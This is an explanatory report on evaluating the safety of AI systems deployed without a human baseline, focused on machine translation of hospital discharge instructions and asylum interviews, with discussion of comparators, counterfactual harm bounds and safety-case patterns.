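# Safety evaluation of AI deployed where no human baseline existed

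## What does it mean to have no human baseline?

Evaluating the safety of an AI system means finding out how often it goes wrong and how its mistakes affect people. Evaluators usually give the same task to the system and to competent people, then compare the results. But some AI systems are deployed where no trained person was doing the job and nobody present can tell whether the output is right. Much of the evidence on such cases comes from machine translation in hospitals, asylum offices and schools.

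For example, a doctor in an emergency department at night might treat a woman who reads Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Before sending her home, the doctor types instructions in English about her tablets, her wound and the symptoms she should return for, pastes them into Google Translate and prints the result. The doctor cannot read the translation, and no translator has seen it.

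The scene is invented, but the situation is ordinary. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that many hospitals have no mechanism for written translation, so emergency staff resort to Google Translate. Carreras Tartak (2026) still described clinicians turning informally to such tools in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Hospitals have generally not approved these tools and cannot audit them.

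### The parts of an ordinary evaluation

An AI system that looks for broken bones in X-rays is easy to test, at least in principle. The task is clear, and radiologists can read the same X-rays. Their measured performance is the human baseline. A later scan shows which bones were broken and so provides the reference standard, a trusted answer that settles whether an output is right. In daily use, a radiologist can also look at the X-ray and overrule the system. A person able to judge the output is a competent checker.

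Translation has the same parts, but people have to supply nearly all of them. The reference standard for a translated page is another translation or an expert's verdict, and a competent checker must read both languages and know the subject. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) says that developers normally benchmark translation systems against quality ratings. Traditionally, getting those ratings takes a bilingual expert for every pair of languages. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that such experts are scarce for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train or test AI on.

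In the emergency department, the task still exists, but little else needed for a human baseline does. The hospital has not measured how well human translators handle such pages in Tigrinya, and it has no second translation to compare with this one. The doctor knows the intended meaning and the patient can read the Tigrinya, but neither can check the translation alone, and they have no common language in which to check it together.

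An error that neither of them recognises is a hidden failure. Some errors can be noticed from the wording alone. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) mentions discharge instructions in which "take with food" came out as "eat it as food", which a patient might well find odd. A wrong number of tablets is harder to notice because it can look as plausible as the right one.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It requires developers who use a human baseline to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how they scored and the conditions they were tested under. Developers who have no baseline must explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. In hospital translation,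 the reasons for having no baseline vary a good deal, and people tend to conflate four of them.

### Four situations behind the phrase

Sometimes no service ever existed. Contra Costa Health, a public system in California, employs 11 full-time interpreters and must support more than a dozen languages, including rare ones such as Khmu. A staff member told Haynes that emergency and maternity patients had come in speaking languages that neither the system nor its fallback, a large commercial interpreting company, could cover. Without a machine, such a patient may have to rely on gestures. Even here, the human baseline is missing only locally, because an evaluator with time and money could find people who know both Khmu and English.

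More often, the law requires a service but the patient does not get it. In the United States, Haynes explains, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act require federally funded hospitals to provide qualified interpreters and translated materials. The 2024 rules under Section 1557 also require a qualified human to review machine translation of critical text, so the doctor with the Tigrinya printout has probably broken them.

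Taira and Orue (2019), in *Language assistance for limited English proficiency patients in a public ED*, measured this gap using 48 hours of records from one public emergency department where interpreters were available by phone and video around the clock. Of 253 patients, 110 asked for an interpreter at registration. Twelve of those saw a certified bilingual clinician, and the records of five others showed that the clinician had used language help. The remaining 93, or 84.5%, had an unmet need. The hospital had recently changed its record system, and clinicians could not see what patients had answered at registration. The figure covers only two days in one department, and a clinician who called an interpreter without noting it was counted as not having called one.

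*Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader, much newer and less extreme estimate. It reviewed 32 studies from 1997 to 2025 and pooled 28 of them. Patients who needed interpretation got a professional interpreter in 29% of encounters (95% confidence interval 20% to 38%). The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults. Rates varied so widely that the prediction interval for a further department runs from 0% to 79%. The 29% figure may be somewhat low, because few of the studies recorded which patients had declined an interpreter or seen a bilingual clinician. The review found no sign of improvement over the years.

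In the same review, the pooled rate was 33% in the United States and 14% elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that Title VI, which makes language help a condition of federal money, may explain part of the difference. The comparison is weak because only six studies came from outside the United States, including a British one from 1997. Even if the law helps, about two thirds of American encounters still take place without a professional.

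Written instructions need separate figures, since an interpreter on the phone leaves the patient nothing to take home:

- Isbey, Badolato and Kline (2022), in *Pediatric emergency department discharge instructions for Spanish-speaking families*, examined a year of visits to two emergency departments treating children. Of 11,545 encounters in which the family asked for a Spanish interpreter, 61% ended with written instructions in Spanish.
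- Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, sampled adults leaving one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. Of 100 who preferred a language other than English, 8 received instructions in that language. For Spanish it was 4 of 20. For a mixed group that included Somali and Tigrinya speakers it was none of 20.
- Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the gaps*, watched 175 adult visits at two New York emergency departments between September 2023 and March 2024. Of the patients who preferred another language, 55% got papers in it, against 99% of English speakers. (The paper's abstract gives the 55% the wrong way round.)

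The hospitals, ages and languages differ too much for these numbers to be read as a trend. Even a sheet in the right language does not always include the doctor's own advice. Jiang and colleagues note that record systems hold ready-made sheets for common conditions in a few languages, but that these are generic and hard for clinicians to edit.

When no professional interpreter is available, relatives or untrained staff often interpret. *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care* (Chen, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 American primary care doctors between October 2024 and April 2025. About half (50.4%) regularly used professional interpreters, and slightly more (53.0%) regularly used relatives or untrained staff. The pattern looks similar in hospital wards. *Impact of language concordant care on comprehension and adherence*, a small survey published in April 2026, asked inpatients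 about infection-control instructions. Relatives or other informal helpers had interpreted for 26 (65%) of those who preferred another language. Three patients had not understood the instructions, and none of them had had an informal helper or a hospital interpreter. Three patients are too few to prove much, but informal help is a real alternative to a machine, and researchers can measure its quality. Li and colleagues cite a study in which professional interpreters made fewer errors than the alternatives (12% against 22%).

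The last possibility is that a professional service exists but comes too late. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, where roughly 70% of patients speak Spanish, interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating one patient's discharge papers, which limited them to about four discharges a day. LanguageLine, a commercial provider, advertises human-reviewed translation of discharge papers within two to four hours. In the New York departments, the discharge conversation took about three minutes, and few patients who are ready to leave will wait hours for a document.

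Cost is also an obstacle, but for short texts it looks like the smaller one. Haynes puts translation at roughly $0.10 to $0.30 a word, so the typical personalised note in the New England sample, at 178 words, would cost between $18 and $53 before any minimum charge.

### Why the difference matters

For most hospital translation, then, it is untrue that no human baseline ever existed, because professional translators exist and some hospitals employ them. But their work on the same documents hasn't been measured, or they aren't available when patients are discharged. An evaluator can close the first gap in advance by giving a hundred discharge notes to both the machine and qualified translators, then having other experts mark the translations without knowing which are which. This is a modest project for Spanish but would be hard for Khmu, where the claim that a comparison is infeasible should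 be taken seriously.

The label also determines the comparator, which is whatever evaluators compare the AI with: no service, improvised help or a professional service. A translation tool may look valuable compared with no translation but poor compared with a phone interpreter who was available all along. The choice of comparator therefore changes any estimate of counterfactual harm (how much worse off a person is with the system than without it). In the department that Taira and Orue studied, most patients got no service, although the hospital had one. Showing clinicians the patient's answer might have helped more there than any translation software. In New York, one obstacle was that staff sometimes had to go and find a shared tablet computer.

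Loose usage also carries the risk that a hospital will describe an unmet legal duty as a place where no service existed. This makes its failure to provide the service seem unavoidable, and a cheap tool can then become the permanent answer. Children's Hospital Los Angeles uses the same technology differently. Machines now draft the Spanish, but interpreters still spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting each draft before the family gets it.

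One patient can also pass through several of these situations in a single visit. Jiang and colleagues saw staff use an interpreter for most of a visit but not while the nurse went over the discharge papers. One study in the review by Li and colleagues recorded professional interpreters in 8 of 10 assessments by a doctor but in only 12 of 66 later reassessments. An evaluator therefore has to ask about the particular moment when the machine is used, because asking whether the hospital has an interpreting service is too coarse.

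### Machine translation in brief

Two kinds of system now do most of this work. Dedicated translation models learn from large collections of sentences paired with human translations. They convert the source sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context, then produce the translation piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation given the source and the words already produced. Google Translate has long been the best-known service of this type. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text in many languages. Further training makes them follow many kinds of instructions, including requests to translate.

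Users can ask a general model for plainer wording or tell it who the reader is. But Carpuat and colleagues observe that when translation is one step in a longer task, people may not realise a machine has translated anything. In spoken interpretation, software also has to turn speech into text before translating it and then read the result aloud, which leaves no time for anyone to review the translation.

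Hardly any users of machine translation can check its output. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators. They also cite a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly without formal training.

Translation quality varies by language largely because the amount of training text does. Anyaegbuna and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. A model that has seen few examples of a medical term has little basis for choosing the right word, but it will usually produce something anyway. Jue (2026), an emergency doctor in Seattle, ran a small experiment with translators at Harborview Medical Center, who worked from machine output without seeing the original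 English. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate had produced nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

Newer models have narrowed the gap for some languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. On an automatic score of preserved meaning, Tagalog (0.950) and Haitian Creole (0.955) scored about the same as Spanish (0.954) and Vietnamese (0.953), though agreement with professional translations was lower for the low-resource languages. They warn that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence. The documents were also polished education leaflets, which are easier to translate than notes typed at the end of a shift.

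The choice of tool also matters. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (April 2026) found that medical translators rated ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate similarly overall, but that ChatGPT-4 was clearly better in Albanian. Separate studies examine how often translation errors could injure someone.

None of this helps the woman with the Tigrinya printout much, because languages with little text online also tend to have few medical translators on call and few experts to mark a test. Machine translation is therefore likely to be least reliable where hospitals have the least to compare it with.

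## What should the AI be compared with when the alternative is no service?

An error rate means little unless we know what care, if any, the patient would have received without the AI. Evaluators can choose from at least four comparators, each suited to a different question.

Suppose that 10 in 100 patients who go home with a machine's printout have a bad outcome, such as taking a medicine wrongly or coming back too late. The table compares this rate with the rates under other arrangements. All the numbers are invented.

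| Comparator | Question it answers | Bad outcomes per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No service (an English sheet and nothing else) | Are patients better off than if the hospital had installed nothing? | 30 |
| Improvised help (a relative, a bilingual porter) | Does the machine beat what people already do? | 18 |
| A professional service (a qualified translator) | Does the machine reach the standard patients are owed? | 4 |
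| The best affordable service (a machine draft that an interpreter corrects) | Is the raw printout the best use of the hospital's money? | 6 |

Compared with no service, the printout prevents bad outcomes for 20 patients in 100, but it leads to 6 more bad outcomes per 100 than a qualified translator would.

When there is no service, people usually try to get help some other way. A patient with an English sheet may ring a cousin or ask a neighbour, and Chen and colleagues found that doctors often rely on relatives too. If 60 of the 100 patients would have found a relative to help and 40 would have found nobody, the realistic figure without the tool is about 23 bad outcomes. An evaluator who assumes 30 overstates the tool's benefit. Finding out what patients do now takes some fieldwork, but existing methods are enough.

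The best affordable service is the most useful comparator for a hospital deciding what to buy, and also the least stable, because it changes with budgets and technology. A hospital that could afford to have interpreters correct the machine's drafts, as Children's Hospital Los Angeles does, learns little from hearing that an uncorrected printout beats nothing. That comparison can justify replacing nothing with the printout, but it cannot justify stopping there. (Whether an institution may morally settle for "nothing" as its comparator is a separate argument.)

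### Harm to one person and net benefit

Net benefit is an average. The figure of 20 patients in 100 is what remains after any losses have cancelled some of the gains. Counterfactual harm keeps the losses separate. For one person, it is:

harm = max(0, outcome without the system − outcome with it)

A good recovery scores 1 and a bad outcome scores 0. If a patient would have recovered without the printout but does badly because it led her to take the wrong dose, the harm is 1. If she would have done badly either way, the harm is 0. If the printout rescues her, the subtraction gives −1, which the formula turns into 0, so her benefit does not offset another patient's harm.

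The definition comes from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which formalises an older idea in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. On that account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the paper's full formula averages over what a causal model of the situation predicts. The paper defines benefit as the reverse of harm and proves that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the net gain. Net benefit is therefore a valid quantity, but it can be positive however large the harm is, provided the benefit is larger.

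The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so counting survivors in a trial would not distinguish them. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

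Machine translation could resemble the lethal treatment more than its users expect. A patient given an English sheet she cannot read knows she doesn't understand it and may look for help, but if she is given a fluent translation with a wrong dose, she no longer has that reason to ask.

Someone who cares about this difference can give harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. A hospital might find a similar tradeoff by keeping the AI away from dosages, though it can't assume the numbers would be as favorable.

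The formula does not choose the comparator. Richens and colleagues call it the default action and leave the choice to whoever is asking. Their examples show how much depends on it:

- A patient receives the gentler treatment and dies. The natural default is no treatment, and the treatment did no harm.
- Clinical guidelines require a treatment, the doctor gives none and the patient dies. The natural default is now the required treatment, and doing nothing counts as harmful.
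- A bystander with no duty of care does nothing. The default is to do nothing, so the bystander has failed to help but has not harmed anyone.

A hospital that American law requires to provide language help has a duty to its patients, as a doctor does, and can't be judged as a bystander. Suppose a patient takes a wrong dose because of a mistranslation. She would have done just as badly with an English sheet, so her harm is 0 compared with no service. But she would have recovered with the qualified translator the hospital should have provided, so her harm is 1 compared with that service. If the hospital reports only the comparison with no service, it is judging itself as if it had no duty to provide language help.

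*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition, which uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when another available action would have led to something better. This suits cases where people are owed a minimum standard. Richens and colleagues reply that under this definition, too many people count as having caused harm. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and a second will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies whatever the officer does. Richens and colleagues show that the definition counts the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows the analyst to imagine a rescue while assuming that the first sharpshooter still doesn't fire.

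The default-action version is still in use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same formula to the harm that an AI agent's internal model predicts from the agent's decisions. The default-action version is practical for hospitals because it makes the comparator visible, so others can object to it.

### How many people could be worse off?

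In the comparison with no service, bad outcomes fall from 30% to 10%. This drop does not establish that the tool helped 20% of patients and had no effect on the rest.

Each of 100 patients belongs to one of four groups: fine either way, badly off either way, helped (bad without the tool, fine with it) or harmed (fine without it, bad with it). Two facts constrain the sizes of these groups:

badly off either way + helped = 30

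badly off either way + harmed = 10

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the tool helped 20 more patients than it harmed. It does not show how many it harmed. That number cannot be below 0, and it cannot be above 10, because everyone harmed is among the 10 who had a bad outcome with the tool. Both extremes fit the data perfectly:

| Group | If the tool harmed nobody | If it harmed as many as possible |
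|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | 70 | 60 |
| Badly off either way | 10 | 0 |
| Helped | 20 | 30 |
| Harmed | 0 | 10 |

The tool may have left anywhere from 0% to 10% of patients worse off than they would have been with no service. If the figure is 10%, the tool would have caused every bad outcome among its users.

A randomised trial is the best way to obtain the 30% and the 10%. It assigns patients by chance, so the two groups are alike on average and the difference in their outcomes is the tool's effect. But a trial shows each patient's outcome either with the tool or without it, never both, so the two columns of the table would produce identical trial results, even with a million participants and no dropouts.

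Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved the general result. The share of people whom a change harms lies between these two limits:

lowest possible = max(0, bad outcomes with the change − bad outcomes without it)

highest possible = the smaller of (good outcomes without the change) and (bad outcomes with it)

Trial data cannot determine the share exactly, however much is collected, except in degenerate cases, such as when everyone who used the tool did well. In the example, the share lies between max(0, 10 − 30) = 0 and min(70, 10) = 10. The same reasoning applies when the average effect is zero, and Kallus concludes that such a change cannot "in earnest be called 'harmless'".

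More information about the patients can reveal harm that the overall figures don't show. Suppose the hospital recorded whether anyone at home reads English, and half the patients had such a person. For them, bad outcomes rose from 10% to 15%, perhaps because families stopped reading the English sheet. For the other half, bad outcomes fell from 50% to 5%. The overall rate still fell from 30% to 10%, which on its own is consistent with the tool harming no one. But the rise in the first half means that the tool harmed at least 5% of that half, or 2.5% of all patients, so the hospital knows to worry about patients who have an English reader at home.

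The upper limit can change too. Suppose instead that one patient in five was certain to have a bad outcome without the tool, and that the tool cut their risk to 30%. For everyone else, the rate fell from 12.5% to 5%. The totals are again 30% and 10%. The tool cannot have harmed the first group, because they would all have had a bad outcome without it. It can have harmed at most 5% of the others, or 4% of all patients. Hidden harm is therefore least concerning where the alternative really was hopeless, which is another reason to check whether it was.

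Narrowing the limits further requires assumptions. An analyst might assume that the tool never harms anyone, or that people who would do well without it also tend to do well with it. In their critique *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out that no data can test such assumptions, since they concern what would happen to the same person both with and without the tool. In translation, the assumptions are also less plausible than they look, because the patients who would have managed well alone, with a helpful cousin or some English, have the most to lose by trusting a wrong printout.

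A planner may be able to decide without closing the gap. If the planner thinks that harming one patient is as bad as failing to help *w* patients, the tool is worth having when it helps at least *w* times as many patients as it harms. In the worst case here, it helps 30 and harms 10, so it is worth having for any *w* up to 3. A planner who sets *w* at 2 can therefore approve the tool without knowing the true figure, but one who sets it at 5 needs better evidence.

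Unlike evaluators of drugs, evaluators of translation can also give the same discharge note to the machine and to a human translator and compare the errors in the two versions. They cannot pair patient outcomes in this way.

### When pairwise comparisons go round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud mainly address how to rank more than two options, which a hospital with four comparators usually has to do. They show that comparing options in pairs and choosing whichever leaves more people better off can produce a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their hypothetical example concerns latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

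The six outcomes, from worst to best, are death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The last three columns of the table give each option's average score under three ways of valuing those outcomes.

| Option | What happens | Scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Scores 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Scores 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
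|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong drugs, 1/2 are cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak drugs, 1/6 are cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Leaving the scores aside for now, a doctor could compare the options two at a time and switch whenever at least half the patients would be better off. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, and a cure is better than any outcome without treatment, so the doctor would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics. The doctor would then switch to weak antibiotics, which are better than strong ones for at least half the patients because everyone who would have had the worst kind of resistance gets a better outcome. Yet together the two switches leave between two thirds and five sixths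 of patients worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

This happens because the count gives small and large losses equal weight. Avoiding death adds one to the tally of people helped, and so does avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities instead. The evaluator assigns a value to every outcome, averages the values for each option and picks the option with the highest average. Because each option has a single score, the ranking cannot form a cycle. A trial can also estimate these averages directly, without guessing what would have happened to each person under another option.

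The drawback is that someone has to set the values. With the simple scores from 1 to 6, all three options tie. The next set puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last. The final set, which rates latent infection as nearly as good as a cure, reverses that order. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that values can be chosen to produce any order of the three.

Their objection is stronger against counting the people harmed than against the formula in Richens and colleagues, which subtracts utilities and so accounts for the size of each loss. If gains and losses count equally, that formula ranks options just as expected utility does. If harm gets extra weight, the ranking is still consistent as long as the evaluator measures every option against the same comparator. The circle also cannot arise when outcomes are simply good or bad, so the limits of 0% and 10% still stand. But real discharges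 are rarely so simple, and a hospital that classes both an itchy rash and a fatal overdose as a "bad outcome" avoids the circle by discarding the most important information, the severity of each outcome.

For translation tools, the practical danger is chaining comparisons. One study might find that relatives leave more patients better off than no help does, and another might find that a machine leaves more patients better off than relatives do. Those results would not show that the machine leaves more patients better off than no help does. The danger grows over time because a tool introduced where there was no service becomes the baseline for its successor. Evaluators should therefore keep the original comparator in every later test. Expected utility seems the better guide to which option to choose, but the limits on harm should be reported beside it, since an average cannot show whether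 the people who gain are the same people who bear the risk.

### Writing the outcomes down before deployment

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025), of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, propose a way to think about this question before a system is switched on. Their first step is to list every way the AI could change an outcome, for better or worse, and ask whether anyone would find out about each change.

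Their running example is a clinician who uses AI to read scans for cancer. Converted to 1,000 patients, their illustrative numbers are:

| What the AI changes | Patients per 1,000 | Chance that anyone discovers it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician finds a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% |
| She misses a cancer she would have found | 10 | 80% |
| She raises a false alarm she would not have raised | 70 | 10% |
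| She avoids a false alarm she would have raised | 90 | 1% |

Discovery is more likely after a missed cancer than after a correct diagnosis, because only a missed cancer triggers a review. On Lehner and Yeo's scale, diagnoses are worth 0.18 per patient without the AI and 0.40 with it. But the clinic also faces lawsuits and bad publicity when a review blames the AI for a missed cancer. Once they include these harms, multiplied by the chance of discovery, the value of using the AI drops to 0.15, so the clinic would do better to refuse the AI even though it helps patients.

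The paper was written partly to prevent that result. It opens with Cruise, a robotaxi company that reported far fewer crashes than human drivers. Cruise lost its California licence after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, which a human driver would probably not have done.

If nobody in a hospital reads Tigrinya, nobody there can check a translation tool's work, so the harm it causes goes undiscovered. If every chance of discovery in the example is set to zero, the value to the clinic of using the AI rises from 0.15 to 0.40, although patients are no better off. An institution that follows its own interests will therefore be too cautious about AI when its mistakes are visible and not cautious enough when they are hidden.

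Lehner and Yeo describe something close to this in American courts, where a program called COMPAS is widely used to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. COMPAS has probably contributed to the parole of people who went on to commit serious crimes, but these errors cannot be traced to it because the process does not record what the decision would have been without it. Such errors would be easier to trace to a better program that replaced COMPAS, because when someone the new program had recommended for parole committed a crime, journalists could work out what COMPAS would have advised. No one could identify the people either program wrongly kept in prison, since they never get the chance to show that they would have behaved well.

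They propose running the new program alongside the old one to reveal the mistakes of each. A hospital could similarly send a random sample of machine-translated notes to a qualified translator. Even before that, it could fill in the table for discharge instructions. Patients whom the printout saves will recover unnoticed, while injuries it causes will be discovered only if someone keeps the printout and later shows it to a person who reads both languages. If the hospital has to leave the entry for injuries blank, its plan has no way to detect them.

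Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, reach a stricter conclusion about hidden errors. They analysed 774 examples of AI in use, including 261 cases of harm, to find warning signs that a team could spot before building anything. One test is whether a product would often add risk to the situation that existed before it. A tired driver may already swerve, for example, but a lane warning that keeps sounding for no reason can distract the driver and make a crash more likely. They also hold that a product may not be feasible at all when its errors are severe, hard to detect and hard to correct. A clinic has no self-interested reason to count an error that nobody can discover, but Saxena and colleagues treat such an error as a reason not to build. Their approach is better for evaluating safety, though a flat refusal would also deprive patients in the "hopeless without it" group,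 to whom the tool could do little harm.

### A safety case without a right answer

Some organisations want a safety case before they deploy anything. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers developed the method for fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) adapts it to AI and includes a pattern for tasks with no reference standard, called "marginal risk without ground truth".

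In this pattern, the developer tries to show that the system is at least as safe as something people already accept, rather than that it is right. The developer first names a comparator and shows that it does the same task under the same conditions. The developer then collects indirect measures: whether the system gives stable answers when someone rewords the input, how it performs on controlled tests, and how it copes when people or other AI systems try to make it fail. The developer combines these to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the system is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. Finally, the developer justifies the comparator itself.

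Lee and colleagues apply the pattern to a government pilot that scores bids for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid separately and then settle their differences. The pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which received the bid and the scoring rules but no past decisions. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the team compared how often each pair of scorers disagreed. On 200 synthetic bids, two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI 2.8% of the time. The acceptable limit was 5%, and the team concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

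That evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A gap of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. The 5% limit also applies to the inconsistency rate, but the pattern requires a limit on the difference between the two processes. A system that disagreed with its human partner 4.9% of the time would have met the limit despite doing clearly worse than a second official. Agreement is also a weak measure of correctness, because if the AI and the official both favour well-written bids over good ones, they will agree and both be wrong.

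Even so, the pattern suits the tender office well, because the office has advantages that a hospital with Tigrinya patients lacks. Two officials were already doing the job, and the 3.0% came from their disagreements. One of them stays on and can read every bid the AI scores. Procurement policy had already approved the two-person process, so Lee and colleagues did not have to justify it.

The argument depends on having a human process to compare the AI with. Where there was no translator, there is no inconsistency rate to compare against, and a claim that the AI is "no worse" can be tested only on what happens to patients. The pattern also allows another AI system as the comparator, but Jue's translators found that ChatGPT and Google Translate both invent words in Tigrinya, so showing that one is no worse than the other would prove very little. Comparing the AI with whatever the hospital does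 now fails for a different reason. If current practice breaks the law, nobody has accepted it, and showing that it is acceptable, the step that the tender office skipped, becomes the hardest part of the case.

To use this pattern honestly, a hospital would first have to measure a human baseline on its own notes. Doing so would also identify at least a few people who could tell the hospital when the machine was wrong.

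## What has machine translation done to asylum claims?

A person who asks for asylum often has little evidence beyond their own account of what happened. Officials and judges therefore test the account, largely by checking whether it stays the same each time the person gives it. A mistranslation can make the account seem to change, and an official may well notice the inconsistency but take it for a lie.

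A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, which international law forbids under the principle of non-refoulement. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) argues that governments risk breaching this principle when they return people without providing adequate language services.

### From one wrong word to a refusal

In Britain, an asylum seeker's account passes between languages several times. EIN, an immigration-law information service, describes a screening interview that collects basic personal details and a more detailed interview that usually follows months or years later. Claimants also submit written statements, and those who appeal a refusal are cross-examined at a tribunal. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, points out that people in the United States must complete the application entirely in English, even in detention.

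An invented case shows how a small error can travel through these stages:

1. A woman writes in Pashto that she hid from armed men alone. A translation tool turns "I hid" into "we hid". She cannot read the English, so she signs it.
2. Months later, an official asks her through an interpreter who was with her. She answers that nobody was.
3. The official compares the two English records and finds that they disagree about a central event. He doesn't read Pashto and has no reason to look at the original.
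4. He decides that she has changed her story. Having disbelieved her about this, he gives less weight to the rest of her account and refuses the claim.
5. On appeal, she blames the translation. Someone who had invented the story might say the same, so the judge wants proof.

Judges treat such disagreements as serious. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2024-001525*, a man had written that a boy stepped in front of his car to force him to stop, but he gave a different account in his interview. The first judge called this "a very significant discrepancy", and also remarked that a consistent account is not necessarily a true one. One contradiction can therefore harm a claim much more than consistency helps it.

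Claiming that a translation was wrong doesn't always help an asylum seeker's case. Kamil, who observed asylum hearings, recorded one in which a Home Office representative quoted an appellant as saying that a mother had threatened to kill her daughter. The appellant, speaking Kurdish Sorani, said that the mother had been warning the daughter to run away. The representative replied that the appellant had confirmed understanding the interpreter. But an appellant can understand an interpreter's questions without being able to check the English record of the answers. In another appeal, reported in Solicitors Journal's *IK v Home Secretary*, the judge treated claimed translation problems with caution because the appellant spoke fluent English.

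Long accounts are especially exposed. Suppose that an official compares 40 details across two accounts, and that the translation gets each detail wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false discrepancy is:

1 − (1 − p)^40

This comes to about 33% if *p* is 1%, and about 4% if *p* is 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to cluster, but the formula shows why a translation that is 99% accurate could still be dangerous here, and how much a better tool could help.

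A translation error can harm an asylum claim without creating any contradiction. In *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who work with migrants, describes a survivor of domestic violence who said that "mi jefe" had abused her. The phrase literally means "my boss", but some Spanish speakers use it for their father. According to Respond, AI translated it literally and the authorities initially denied her asylum. If the tool had made this mistake in every document, her accounts would have been consistent but would still have named the wrong abuser.

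### A translation app at the first interview

The clearest official record of a translation app affecting an asylum seeker's credibility is *UI-2023-005215* (2024), a decision by Britain's Upper Tribunal about a man from Georgia known as IV. The Upper Tribunal can correct legal errors made by the First-tier Tribunal, which decides asylum appeals. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a translation app for IV's initial interview in January 2020. His grounds of appeal identified the app as Google Translate.

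At the start of his next interview, in February 2021, IV questioned the accuracy of his recorded answers. About six weeks later the Home Office refused his claim, citing discrepancies that included those answers. The First-tier judge dismissed his appeal in August 2023, remarking among other things that IV had blamed the military for his kidnapping in one interview and had said in another that he feared the government. Either a loose translation or a change in his story could explain that difference.

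The Upper Tribunal set the decision aside in February 2024, with the Home Office's agreement. It held that the judge could not disbelieve IV for inconsistency without first considering his complaint about the app. The app was not the only reason, because the judge had made other serious errors, including failing to take in IV's explanation of why he had been kidnapped. The tribunal did not find that the app had mistranslated anything. The case shows that officials used an app, that its output counted against a claimant, and that a judge ignored his objection.

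The Upper Tribunal added that if the Home Office wanted to rely on the first interview again, the next judge could expect evidence that the app was reliable. This demand is sensible but would be hard to meet. Developers keep changing these tools, so a test in 2024 would reveal little about the version used in 2020. Even a good average score wouldn't show whether the app had translated a particular answer correctly.

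A recording is far more useful, as a case about a human interpreter shows. DH, a Somali, said he had driven for the Ministry of Internal Security and had been threatened by the armed group Al Shabaab. The Home Office accepted that he would be at risk if his account were true, but disbelieved him, partly because the interview transcript named other ministries. He then obtained a certified translation of the audio. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003090* (2026) explains that he had named the right ministry. The transcript had left this out, wrongly recorded "Ministry of Information", and failed to show that the interpreter, not DH, had said "Ministry of International Security". The tribunal ordered a new hearing.

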